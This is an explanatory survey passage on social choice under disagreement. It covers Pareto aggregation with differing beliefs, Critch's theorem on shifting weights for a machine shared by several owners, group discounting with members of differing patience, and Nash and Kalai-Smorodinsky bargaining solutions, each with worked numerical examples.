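Pivato and Tchouante apply a Pareto condition only to sequences of prospects, such as bets on later and later digits. If every member eventually prefers one sequence to another, the group must not eventually have the opposite preference. If the members agree about at least one pair of lotteries, this condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs, with no negative weights. The condition does not restrict the group's beliefs. Private information causes no problem here, because it may change what Ann expects of the pointer, but her probabilities still approach 50%.

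A separate condition requires the group to respect unanimity about prospects that have the same two possible outcomes, when everyone ranks those outcomes in the same order. If the group meets this condition, its probabilities must be a weighted average of its members', but its utility function can take any form. The urn is a counterexample to this condition too, so a group whose members have private information might reasonably adopt only the first condition.

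| Result | Group's utility | Group's beliefs | Does it matter whether the group averages or updates first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilboa and colleagues | Weighted sum | Weighted average | Yes |
| Billot and Qu | Weighted sum | Weighted average | Yes |
| Brandl | Sum on scales from 0 to 1 | Equal average | Yes |
| Dietrich | Weighted sum | Geometric average | No |
| Pivato and Tchouante, first condition | Weighted sum | Unrestricted | Depends on the beliefs chosen |
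| Pivato and Tchouante, second condition | Unrestricted | Weighted average | Yes |

### Members with more than one probability

The impossibility may arise only because Savage's agents have such precise beliefs. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) studied members who each consider a range of probabilities plausible. Such a member finds one prospect at least as good as another only if it has at least as high an expected utility under every probability in the range. If the group respects all unanimous judgements of this kind, its own range must lie within the range of every member with positive weight.

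The group can therefore take every member into account if their probability ranges overlap. Suppose Ann puts her chance of winning the duel between 40% and 90%, and Ben puts Ann's chance between 10% and 60%. Neither is sure that fighting is better, so they have no shared preference for the group to respect. But if Ann is sure her chance is at least 70% and Ben is sure it is at most 30%, both want to fight, and the group has to ignore one of them.

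Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that overlap is not enough if plausibility comes in degrees. In his model, each member has a function c that is zero for the most plausible probabilities and larger for less plausible ones. The member finds f at least as good as g if

expected utility of f + c(p) ≥ expected utility of g

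for every probability distribution p, so an implausible p has to favour g strongly before it counts against f. If the members' utility functions are independent of one another, the group can give everyone a positive weight only if some distribution is among the most plausible for all of them. If Ann's single best estimate is 51% and Ben's is 50%, the group must ignore one of them, however similar their views are otherwise. This is a severe result, although agents of this kind can have intransitive preferences, which makes them a questionable model for a group evaluation.

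Under Kurata and Nakamura's principle for members who reserve judgement, a group shouldn't find A at least as good as B if no member does. This principle is also harder to follow here, because a group that obeys it can still count everyone when only the utilities are uncertain, but usually can't when the probabilities are.

In Kurata and Nakamura's example, a reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob in one state, and these values are swapped in the other. The status quo is worth 0 to both. Both believe that the first state has a probability between 20% and 80%. Ann doesn't find the status quo at least as good as the reform, because at 80% the reform is worth 10 to her. Bob doesn't either, because at 20% it is worth 10 to him. Under the principle, the group therefore can't find the status quo at least as good, even though the reform's total is −40 in both states. The unanimity is spurious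 here even though Ann and Bob have the same set of beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, with independent utility functions, the principle lets more than one member count only if those who count share a single, precise probability distribution.

They avoid this result by applying the principle only where the members rank the relevant outcomes alike. The group must then add utilities, and for any choice of one plausible distribution from each member, the group must have a belief that is a weighted average of those chosen. Suppose Ann's range for some event is 60% to 80% and Bob's is 20% to 30%. A group that believes only 80% breaks the rule, because if we choose 60% from Ann and 30% from Bob, no weighted average of the two is 80%. A group with any single probability from 30% to 60% satisfies it.

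### Choosing between ex ante and ex post unanimity

The designer of an evaluation for members with different beliefs must decide which of their agreements it has to respect. Members can agree about prospects (ex ante unanimity) or about consequences (ex post unanimity). Mongin's theorem implies that a group cannot respect all ex ante unanimity and also satisfy Savage's axioms, unless its members fit one of the exceptions.

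The usual argument for the ex post approach is that beliefs can be wrong in a way that tastes cannot. A group can accept that Cal likes R and still check Cal's forecast about the permit against the evidence. But the approach doesn't tell the group what to believe, so the designer has to get a probability from another source.

It also depends on a clear line between prospects and consequences. Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse objected that a consequence under one description is an uncertain prospect under a more detailed one. They constructed a case in which a group keeps reversing its preference as it refines its description. Ann's utility of 100 for P, for instance, may already include her forecast of how P will turn out. A designer who takes that number as given accepts some of her beliefs along with her tastes. Mongin adds that spurious unanimity can occur without any uncertainty.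 Two factions may both support a bridge, knowing that it will have two effects, because each welcomes the effect that the other regrets.

One compromise is to respect agreement about prospects unless it amounts to a bet. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) count a unanimous preference only if some shared belief could justify it for every member. This rule permits ordinary trade, where people exchange goods because their tastes differ, but excludes the duel and the gamble on the permit.

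The case for the ex ante approach is strongest when the members must consent to the evaluation, as Critch's two nations must before they build a shared machine. If the machine chooses Q, Ann, Ben and Cal all expect to do worse than they would with the gamble, so they share a reason to replace the machine. A machine that adds their expected utilities, each calculated with that member's own probabilities, scores the gamble at 220.5 and Q at 210, so it chooses the gamble, as they all want. It violates state independence, because its weights in effect change with what it observes. This may be acceptable if only the members bear the results. A government that has to answer to whoever loses the gamble has more reason to use the best available evidence and reject the gamble.

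Under either approach, the members should share their information before the designer chooses a rule. Suppose Cal's 5% comes from a letter that Ann and Ben haven't read, and that after reading it they also put the chance at 5%. The gamble is then worth 57.25 to Ann and 56.75 to Ben, so both prefer Q. Only Cal still wants the gamble, and its expected sum is 208.5, so Q wins under both approaches.

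## Following one plan over time

A machine that acts for a group over a long period makes many decisions and learns between them. Its owners can still settle everything in advance by choosing a policy, which specifies what the machine will do after every possible series of observations. But if the owners disagree about what the machine will observe, or if some are more willing than others to wait for benefits, a fixed set of weights can produce a plan that they would all like to change.

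Critch demonstrates the problem with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon find a cake and can either halve it or give all of it to one of them. A whole cake has a utility of 30 for either person, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, Bob is 90% sure that it will look green, and each knows what the other thinks. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If they agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green, each has an expected utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

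No robot with fixed weights can carry out this agreement. If Alice has less than a third of the total weight, the weighted sum is largest when Bob gets the whole cake, whatever its colour. If she has more than two thirds, she gets the whole cake, and if her weight is between a third and two thirds, they get half each. At exactly one third, halving the cake and giving it all to Bob produce the same weighted sum, so the robot could choose between them by colour, but Alice would still never get more than half.

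### How the weights change

Critch's theorem describes every policy that is Pareto optimal when each member judges it by their own beliefs. For Ann and Ben, these are the policies that start from some weights w_A and w_B and at every stage maximise

w_A × P_A × (Ann's expected utility) + w_B × P_B × (Ben's expected utility).

Here P_A is the probability that Ann originally gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given what it did, and P_B is Ben's. Each expected utility uses that member's own beliefs, updated on the observations. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so we can rescale them to add up to 1:

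Ann's current weight = w_A P_A / (w_A P_A + w_B P_B).

The proof turns two members who disagree into one imaginary decision-maker:

1. Every policy gives Ann and Ben a pair of expected utilities. As we saw earlier, these pairs form a convex set. A policy is therefore Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises w_A times Ann's expected utility plus w_B times Ben's, for some weights that are not negative and add up to 1. (One weight can be zero because Critch uses the weaker definition of Pareto optimality.)
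2. Imagine a decision-maker who believes that somebody tossed a hidden coin before the machine started. With probability w_A, the world works as Ann believes and only her utility counts. Otherwise, it works as Ben believes and only his counts. This decision-maker's expected utility for a policy is the same weighted sum, so a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it is optimal for this mixture of the two world models.
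3. A single decision-maker who remembers everything can find the best policy by choosing the best action at each stage, given the observations so far. Those observations are also evidence about the coin. By Bayes's rule, the probability that it came up for Ann is now her current weight in the formula above.

Critch accepts that the coin is a fiction, since rain cannot show that Ann's interests are the right ones to serve. But the fiction helps explain why the machine avoids Mongin's impossibility theorem: the mixture's utility function depends on how the coin landed. If Ann and Ben have the same beliefs, P_A and P_B are always equal, and Critch's theorem reduces to Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

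Suppose Ann and Ben start with equal weights, and that every day she thinks rain is 80% likely and he thinks it is 20% likely, whatever happened the day before.

| Observed so far | Ann's probability | Ben's probability | Ann's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One rainy day | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Two rainy days | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| A rainy day, then a dry one | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
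| Five rainy days | 0.33 | 0.0003 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The weights change even if the weather has nothing to do with the machine's work. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares this to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer doesn't affect either person's plans, but it decides who gets the money. A follow-up paper, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018), builds a simple agent of this kind and studies its behaviour in a simple environment.

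### Whether the loser should have agreed

After two rainy days, Ben has lost most of his influence, an outcome he gave only a 4% chance when he agreed to the policy. He expected his weight after one day to average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and Ann expected the same for hers. They had in effect bet their influence on the weather, and each expected to win. If Ben's utility function describes his preferences correctly, it already reflects how much he would mind losing, so his later regret does not show that he was wrong to agree.

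But the terms of the bet depend on the initial weights, and weights that suit a single decision may be a bad deal here. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have weights of 1, 1 and 1.8. Q would win if they chose today, but they will choose after seeing tomorrow's weather. Ann and Ben put the chance of rain at 80%, and Cal puts it at 50%. If it rains, the weights become 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and P wins. If it stays dry, they become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, and R wins. Cal expects only 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 55 = 30 from this policy, whereas Q would give Cal 50 for certain.

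Cal should therefore ask for a larger initial weight. With a weight of about 2.49, R still wins if it stays dry, but P and Q tie if it rains. The machine could then break the tie with a lottery that picks P with 10% probability and Q with 90%. Ann expects 62.2 from this policy, Ben 61.4 and Cal 50.25, so all three prefer it to Q. The weights do not determine the lottery's odds, and Critch lists reaching an exact point on the frontier as one of the problems his theorem leaves open.

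Ben would also have lost less weight if he had allowed for the possibility that Ann was right. If he had given her view of the weather a 10% chance and his own 90%, he would have put the probability of two rainy days at 10% and kept 14% of the weight. His weight could never fall below 1/11, because he would always give the observations at least a tenth of the probability that Ann gives them. A member who gives zero probability to something that then happens loses all influence permanently.

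The theorem assumes that the members know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch suggests that members with private information might trade it for weight, but he does not work out a procedure.

The argument for changing the weights is that every member expects to benefit, not that people who forecast badly deserve less. It therefore has little force for people who never agreed to the policy. Members who did agree may still want to back out after losing, and Critch and Russell note that the advantages depend on members staying willing to uphold the contract.

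### When members differ in patience

Members who agree about every probability can still have trouble keeping to a plan if some are more patient than others. Economists usually represent patience by a discount factor, the number by which an agent multiplies a benefit's value for each period of delay. Suppose Ann's discount factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5, and any benefit goes to both.

| Benefit to each member | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | Sum |
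|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 13.5 next period | 12.15 | 6.75 | 18.9 |
| 10 next period | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| 13.5 in two periods | 10.94 | 3.38 | 14.31 |

With equal weights, the group prefers 10 now to 13.5 next period, but it also prefers 13.5 in two periods to 10 in one period. Suppose it plans to wait for the 13.5 and recalculates one period later with the same weights. The choice is now between 10 immediately and 13.5 next period, so the group abandons its plan and takes the 10. Neither member would switch alone, because Ann always prefers to wait for the 13.5 and Ben always prefers the earlier 10.

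Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give a similar example and prove that it is typical. If members value each period's benefits alike but have different discount factors, any weighted sum that gives weight to at least two of these factors is biased towards the present. Ben's part of the sum shrinks faster than Ann's as the delay grows, so the group is more patient about more distant periods. Its discount factor is 0.7 for the first period of delay and 0.76 for the second, and it approaches 0.9 over later periods.

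Using the average discount factor of 0.7 for every period would remove the reversal, but it would violate unanimity. Consider a change that gives each member 47 more now, 140 less next period and 100 more in the period after that:

- Ann gains 47 − 0.9 × 140 + 0.81 × 100 = 2.
- Ben gains 47 − 0.5 × 140 + 0.25 × 100 = 2.
- By the group's calculation, each loses 2, since 47 − 0.7 × 140 + 0.49 × 100 = −2.

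The group would reject a change that both members want. Jackson and Yariv prove that a group that respects unanimity and uses a constant discount factor must use one member's factor. If no two members have the same factor, that member is a dictator.

Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, explain the result with two equations. By Harsanyi's theorem, a group that respects unanimity must give Ann some weight w and Ben 1 − w. A constant group factor d would then have to satisfy

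0.9w + 0.5(1 − w) = d

0.81w + 0.25(1 − w) = d².

But an average of squares is larger than the square of the average unless all the weight is on one number. With equal weights, the left side of the second equation is 0.53, while d² is 0.49. Both equations therefore hold only if w is 0 or 1.

Stéphane Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) proves a related result that also applies when each member consumes something different. A group that respects unanimity, ignores the past and keeps to its plans must use a weighted sum of its members' utilities, which must also be additive. If the group must also rank two options the same way when both are delayed equally, all members need the same constant discount rate. Voting does not solve the problem either, since Jackson and Yariv show that majority voting over streams of benefits produces cycles unless a majority of members share a discount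 factor.

### Commitment and dated weights

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines requirements that we should keep apart:

- Time consistency: if a plan is best today, the rest of it is still best tomorrow.
- Time invariance: the group ranks possible futures the same way at every date, counting from that date.
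- Stationarity: at any given date, delaying two options by the same amount does not change which is better.

Any two of these imply the third. A group that takes account of different discount factors cannot satisfy stationarity, but it can satisfy either of the other two. Equal weights at every date give time invariance, and they are the reason Ann and Ben's group abandoned its plan. For time consistency, each member's weight after t periods must be proportional to

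initial weight × (discount factor)ᵗ.

After one period, Ann's weight is 0.64 and Ben's is 0.36. Taking 10 immediately is then worth 10, while waiting for 13.5 is worth 0.64 × 12.15 + 0.36 × 6.75, or about 10.2, so the group waits as planned. This is the same kind of adjustment as in Critch's theorem, with a discount factor in place of a probability. A machine that commits at the start to the policy with the largest weighted sum will act as if it adjusted the weights this way each period.

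Dated weights favour patient members in the long run. After ten periods, Ben has about 0.3% of the weight. Pakhnin (2021) explains in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* that when members consume separately, an impatient member's consumption eventually approaches zero, however small the difference in patience. But an impatient member receives more at the beginning, so a small share later is not necessarily unfair.

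Millner and Heal illustrate this with twins who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. A planner gives them equal shares. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who still used equal weights would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair. Dated weights prevent this transfer. Using them is equivalent to counting each twin's utility from the day of the inheritance, with constant weights.

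The case for time consistency is strongest for a fixed group like the twins. If successive generations decide how much oil to extract from a national reserve, later citizens may refuse to follow weights they had no part in choosing. Millner and Heal consider time invariance a more realistic description of such decisions, but they don't claim it is the right standard.

The dispute over definitions also affects how to interpret experiments. Jackson and Yariv asked laboratory subjects to choose payment streams for other people with different discount factors. Three quarters showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent. Millner and Heal reply that these subjects made one-off choices and could not revise a plan. On their reading, the experiment shows a failure of stationarity, which we should expect from anyone who takes both patient and impatient people into account.

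A group that cannot commit could let its members change a plan only by unanimous agreement. When the time comes to take 10 or wait for 13.5, Ben wants to take the 10 but Ann does not, so the plan stands. *Discounting Under Disagreement* makes a similar point about plans that are not time consistent but are still renegotiation-proof. Pakhnin describes another approach, in which the planner predicts its own later choices and picks the best plan it will actually follow.

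### Counting future members

Feng and Ke keep a constant discount factor and weaken the unanimity condition instead. In their model, each generation lives for one period but cares about what later generations receive. The group has to follow a unanimous preference only if all future members share it. This allows the group with a factor of 0.7 to reject the change worth 47, −140 and 100. Ann's and Ben's successors in the next period would face only the loss of 140 and the later gain of 100, which would leave them worse off by 50 and 90 respectively.

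The extra members also allow the group to discount at a constant factor of 0.7. Suppose the group gives Ben a weight of 1, his successor 0.2 and the next successor 0.14. A unit of benefit now counts for 1, because only Ben cares about it. A unit next period counts for 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and a unit in the period after that counts for 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.14 = 0.49, which is 0.7 squared. A constant factor below 0.5 would require a negative weight for Ben's successor.

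Feng and Ke prove that, if all members value each period's benefits the same way, the group can give everyone a positive weight exactly when its discount factor is higher than its least patient member's. Ann and Ben's group could use any factor above 0.5. If members value the benefits differently enough, and the group plans far enough ahead, its factor generally has to be higher than its most patient member's, which is 0.9 in this example. Feng and Ke take this as support for a social discount rate near zero, which would give the distant effects of climate policy almost full weight.

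They also interpret the later generations as the members' own future selves, so the same condition could apply to a fixed group. But Ann and Ben already take their future into account when they discount it. If their machine rejects a change that each values at 2, both will prefer a machine that accepts it, unless they want their future selves to have a say of their own.

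## Multiplying gains instead of adding utilities

Fixed weights can produce extreme results even when the members agree about every probability and are equally patient. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the example of two agents who share cakes and whose utility is linear in cake, so that each extra cake is worth as much as the last. Suppose two such agents, Ann and Ben, have ten cakes. If one has even a slightly larger weight, the weighted sum is largest when that agent gets all ten. If their weights are equal, every division has the same sum, so a tiny incentive can decide who gets what. Ngo considers both results unsatisfactory for two agents who want to merge into one.

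A weighted product avoids the problem. If Ann has weight w and gets a cakes, and Ben has weight 1 − w and gets the rest, the group maximises

aʷ × (10 − a)¹⁻ʷ.

At the maximum, moving a crumb from Ben to Ann doesn't change the product, so w/a = (1 − w)/(10 − a), which gives a = 10w. Each member's share of the cakes equals that member's weight. With a weight of 0.51, Ann gets 5.1 cakes, whereas maximizing the weighted sum would give her all ten. If there is only one hat to give away, maximizing the product divides the chance of getting it between them in the same proportions. Some writers call this the geometric rule because the formula is a weighted geometric mean.

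The contrast is this sharp only because utility is linear in cakes. If each person's utility were the square root of their number of cakes, maximizing a weighted sum would also divide the cakes. Ann, with two thirds of the weight, would get eight.

### Nash's solution

Nash arrived at the product, with equal weights, by asking what two people should expect from an agreement. He measured each person's utility from the disagreement point, which is what they get if they do not cooperate, and looked for a rule that picks one point from any convex set of attainable gains. His conditions amount to these four:

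- Efficiency: no attainable point is better for both people.
- Symmetry: if exchanging the two people leaves the set of attainable gains unchanged, they gain equally. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
- Scale invariance: a change in the unit of one person's utility does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the set of options shrinks but still contains the agreement, the agreement stays the same.

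The last condition shares its name with one of Arrow's, but Nash's compares different sets of options under the same preferences, while Arrow's compares different preferences over the same options. The economist William Thomson calls Nash's condition contraction independence, which avoids confusion between the two.

The only rule that satisfies all four conditions maximises the Nash product, the product of the two people's gains. Nash's proof is short:

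1. Find the attainable point with the largest product and choose units so that each person gains 1 there.
2. No attainable point can now have gains that add up to more than 2. Suppose (1.5, 0.7) were attainable. A 10% chance of it, with (1, 1) otherwise, would give (1.05, 0.97), whose product is 1.0185. But 1 was supposed to be the largest product.
3. The attainable set therefore lies on one side of the line where gains add up to 2. Draw a large square that contains the set, has one side along this line and treats the two people alike. If everything in the square were attainable, efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1).
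4. Now shrink the square back to the original set. The point (1, 1) is still available, so by contraction independence it is still the agreement. By scale invariance, we can restore the original units.

The result extends to larger groups. For Ann, Ben and Cal, with S as the disagreement point, Q has the largest product of gains of the three plans, at 180,000. If they can use lotteries, a lottery with about a 17% chance of P and an 83% chance of Q gives them expected gains of 66.7, 65.0 and 42.4, whose product is higher, at about 184,200. The group strictly prefers this lottery to either P or Q, so it violates the independence axiom, as it would in Diamond's case.

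### Choosing the disagreement point

Suppose Ann has an outside offer worth 40 to her if the talks fail. Her gains are now measured from 40, and the product of the gains is largest when P has a 44% chance. Cal's expected utility falls from 42.4 to 30.4 because of an offer that Ann never takes up. If Cal has the offer instead, the group chooses R.

The disagreement point is fairly clear for strangers who can walk away, but less clear for members who already affect one another. If a factory owner may pollute without the neighbours' consent, the neighbours have to pay the owner to stop. If the owner needs their consent, the owner has to pay them for it. The Nash product can't be used to decide which disagreement point is right, because one has to be chosen before the product can be calculated.

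Members may also be able to make the disagreement point worse for each other. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his theory to such threats. Suppose that without threats Ann and Ben would get five cakes each. If Ann can credibly threaten an outcome that is worse than ordinary disagreement by the equivalent of one cake for her and five for Ben, the product of gains is largest when she gets seven and he gets three. That may predict what hard bargainers would agree to well, but a designer who builds it into a shared machine rewards people for being able to hurt each other. It seems better to start from what each member would have if the others left them alone, although several members could still threaten to leave together.

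### Equal gains and equal shares of the maximum

The equal-gains solution, which the economist Ehud Kalai studied in 1977, gives all members the same gain and makes it as large as possible. When exact equality would waste possible gains, we can maximise the smallest gain instead. For Ann, Ben and Cal, both rules choose R, where each gains 55. But they need a common scale for the members' utilities. If we multiply Cal's utilities by 1.8, the choice switches to a lottery with a 27% chance of P and a 73% chance of Q.

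Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule for two people that doesn't depend on the units used to measure their utilities. We divide each person's gain by the most that person could gain from any option acceptable to both, and choose the efficient point where the two fractions are equal. For three members, we can maximise the smallest fraction. Ann can gain at most 100, Ben 90 and Cal 55. A lottery with a 25% chance of P and a 75% chance of Q gives Ann and Cal 70% of their maximum and Ben 75%, and no lottery gives all three more than 70%.

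| Rule, with lotteries allowed | Choice | Ann | Ben | Cal | Depends on members' units? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | P | 100 | 90 | 5 | Yes |
| Relative utilitarianism | Q | 60 | 60 | 50 | No |
| Nash | 17% P, 83% Q | 66.7 | 65.0 | 42.4 | No |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 25% P, 75% Q | 70.1 | 67.6 | 38.6 | No |
| Equal gains | R | 55 | 55 | 55 | Yes |

Pivato points out another difference, which is that relative utilitarianism, like the plain sum, takes from one member whenever another gains more on the chosen scale. The equal-gains rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule never make such trades, but Nash's rule makes some of them because it compares proportional changes. For example, a small change that raises Ann's gain by 3% and lowers Cal's by 2% increases the product. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves formal versions of the claim that Nash's compromise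 leans towards the sum. This need not show in every comparison. In the table, Nash's 17% chance of P is closer to Kalai and Smorodinsky's 25% than to relative utilitarianism's zero.

### The objection to contraction independence

Ten cakes also illustrate the main objection to Nash's conditions. Suppose Ben can eat at most five cakes, which rules out the divisions that gave him more. The even division is still available, so contraction independence requires Ann and Ben to still choose it. Ben now gets his maximum of five cakes, while Ann gets half of her maximum of ten. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) reports that Thomson asked of a member whose options shrink in this way, "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule does move the compromise against Ben, giving Ann 6⅔ cakes and Ben 3⅓.

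Nash defended the condition as a matter of consistency. If two people would choose an even division from a large set of options, they should be willing to rule out the options they would have turned down. This argument is convincing if the group has a fixed objective, since removing lower-scoring options cannot change which one scores highest. It is less convincing if the agreement reflects bargaining power, because Ben's power may have depended on the options he lost.

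Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with a condition called monotonicity. Roughly, it requires that Ben not end up worse off when the set of options grows so that, for every utility Ann might get, Ben could get at least as much as before, while Ann's maximum stays the same. Nash's rule violates this condition. Suppose Ann and Ben can choose a compromise worth 75 to each, or either of two options worth 100 to one of them and nothing to the other. Nash's rule selects the compromise. If a new option gives Ann 100 and Ben 70, the rule selects that one, and Ben loses 5 although his opportunities have improved. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives both of them 76.9, using a lottery between the new option and Ben's favourite.

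Rachmilevitch notes that among rules satisfying symmetry, scale invariance and a weak form of efficiency, Nash's is the only one that satisfies contraction independence, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only monotonic one.

The drawback of monotonicity is that the agreement then depends on extreme options that nobody expects to adopt. Plan T, for example, gives Cal 110 and the others nothing. Adding T to the menu has no effect on Nash's lottery, but under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule it raises Cal's expected utility from 38.6 to 57.6. Under relative utilitarianism, adding it made Cal worse off.

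Two theorems from 2025 weaken Nash's condition but keep a form of the product. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, applies the condition only when all members have the same maximum gain as each other, both before and after options are removed. A group that also meets standard conditions on efficiency, units, impartiality and continuity must score each option by a weighted product of the members' fractions of their maximum gains, with weights that can vary from option to option. In the simplest versions, the group scores each option with whichever permitted weights make its score lowest, so the member with the smallest fraction gets as much weight as is permitted. Nash's rule is the special case where only equal weights are permitted, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the one where all weights are.

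Suppose Ann and Ben permit weights from 0.4 to 0.6. When Ben can eat at most five cakes, Ann's share near the even division is a smaller fraction of her maximum than Ben's is of his, so her weight is 0.6. She gets six cakes and Ben gets four, which is 60% of her maximum and 80% of his. This division lies between those given by the two older rules. The theorem does not determine the range of weights, so the members still have to decide how much the loss of an option should count against the person who lost it.

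Nakada and Nakamura keep the part of Nash's condition that Thomson questioned and weaken another part. When a rule can choose several options at once, the set-valued version of the condition also requires that if two options are chosen together, adding new options cannot leave only one of them chosen. Suppose a group cannot decide between an equal outcome E and an unequal outcome U with a higher total. If a new outcome becomes available that is better than E for everyone but still hard to compare with U, the group should be able to drop E and keep U, which the original condition forbids.

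Their weaker conditions lead to what they call coarse Nash solutions. In one version, the group rejects an option only if another has a larger weighted product under every set of weights it considers reasonable. If Ann and Ben consider weights from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable, they keep every division of ten cakes that gives Ann between four and six. This suits a group that is unsure how much bargaining power each member has, but the group still needs another way to choose among the options it keeps.

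The product can also be derived without contraction independence. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) starts from the psychological principle that people notice a change in proportion to what they already have. Players reach Nash's agreement if they are equally sensitive, and a weighted version of it if they are not. This helps explain why bargainers might agree on the product, but it doesn't make the result fair.

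Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, weakens contraction independence too but ends up with a sum. He applies it only when removing options leaves every member's maximum unchanged, and adds that randomising must never help or hurt. An option that is best when lotteries are unavailable must remain among the best when they are available, and any mixture of equally good options must be equally good. The argument for two people runs as follows:

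1. Suppose each can gain at most 1, and the efficient options are (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), in a set that treats the two alike. By symmetry the group chooses both.
2. If the group can now use lotteries, both options remain among the best, and so does every mixture of them. All points with a sum of 1.6 are therefore equally good.
3. Any other set with the same maximum gains and a largest sum of 1.6 fits inside this one, so the group must choose its points with the largest sum.

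Adding the members' gains, once each member's best gain is scaled to 1, is relative utilitarianism. In the main example, Nash's rule chooses Q when lotteries are not allowed but a mixture of P and Q when they are, so it fails the condition on randomising. Peitler adds that professional arbitrators rarely split the difference. The American Arbitration Association reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases. But a legal dispute often has a right answer, whereas neither Ann nor Ben is in the right about who should get the cakes.

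### Nash's point as a weighted sum

The product and the sum are more closely related than the cake examples suggest, because Nash's point, which maximises the product of gains, also maximises a weighted sum of them. The second step of Nash's proof showed that when the units are chosen so that everyone's gain at this point equals 1, no attainable point has a larger sum. In the original units, each member's weight is inversely proportional to that member's gain at Nash's point.

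Nash's barter example shows this without lotteries. Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and have no money. The product of their gains is largest if Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the weights are 1 for Bill and 12/5 = 2.4 for Jack.

| Object | First owner | Value to Bill | Value to Jack | Jack's value × 2.4 | Final owner |
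|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 | 9.6 | Jack |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 | 4.8 | Jack |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 | 2.4 | Jack |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 | 4.8 | Jack |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 | 2.4 | Bill |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 | 2.4 | Bill |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 | 2.4 | Bill |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 | 4.8 | Bill |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 | 4.8 | Jack |

Every object goes to the person who values it more on the weighted scale. Any weight for Jack between 2 and 3 would give the same division, because this point is a corner of the frontier.

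For Ann, Ben and Cal, the gains of 66.7, 65.0 and 42.4 give weights of about 1, 1.03 and 1.57. P and Q then tie with a weighted sum of 200.2, and R has 197.9. Every mixture of P and Q has the same weighted sum as P and Q, so the weights alone do not determine the 17% lottery. At Nash's point, however, each member's weighted gain is 66.7. No lottery could give all three more than this, because the total would then exceed 200.2. The lottery is therefore best both for a group that adds weighted utilities and for one that maximises the smallest weighted gain.

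*Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining* traces this double description to the economist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1969 distinguished "efficiency" weights from "equity" weights. Nash's point is where the same weights can serve both purposes.

Garrabrant uses the result to argue for the Nash product. A utilitarian, he says, needs to know how much each person counts and what unit to use for each person's utility. An egalitarian who maximises the smallest utility needs a zero and a unit for each person. Garrabrant thinks we can make progress on how much people count and on the zeros, but he has no good answer about the units. The Nash product does not require us to choose units, and for some choice of units, both the utilitarian and the egalitarian will accept the outcome it selects.

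The argument needs a qualification, which Garrabrant added after readers questioned whether the agreement was unique. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have weights of 0.05, 2 and 1, so their weighted gains under P are 5, 180 and 5. P has the largest weighted sum. It also has the largest minimum, because every other option gives Ann a weighted gain below 5. Both rules therefore select P, even though its product is much smaller than that of Nash's lottery. The agreement is unique only if we also require everyone's weighted gain to be equal.

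Even with this requirement, the agreement between the two rules is not evidence that the units are right, because we chose the units to make the rules agree. Cal's utility counts 1.57 times as much as Ann's only because Cal gains less from the lottery. If the original table used a common scale, a utilitarian would still prefer P and an egalitarian would still prefer R. The argument is better suited to members who have no common scale and want a compromise that each side can describe in its own terms.

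### Whether an efficient merger must add utilities

One reply to Ngo is that two agents who merge efficiently will maximise a weighted sum whatever rule they bargain by. They will end up on the Pareto frontier, and, as in Critch's proof, every point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum. Bargaining decides which point they choose, and the weights follow from that point. If the frontier is curved there, the weights are enough to determine the point without a coin toss, but if it is flat, the agents may need a toss at the start to decide which weighted sum their successor will maximise.

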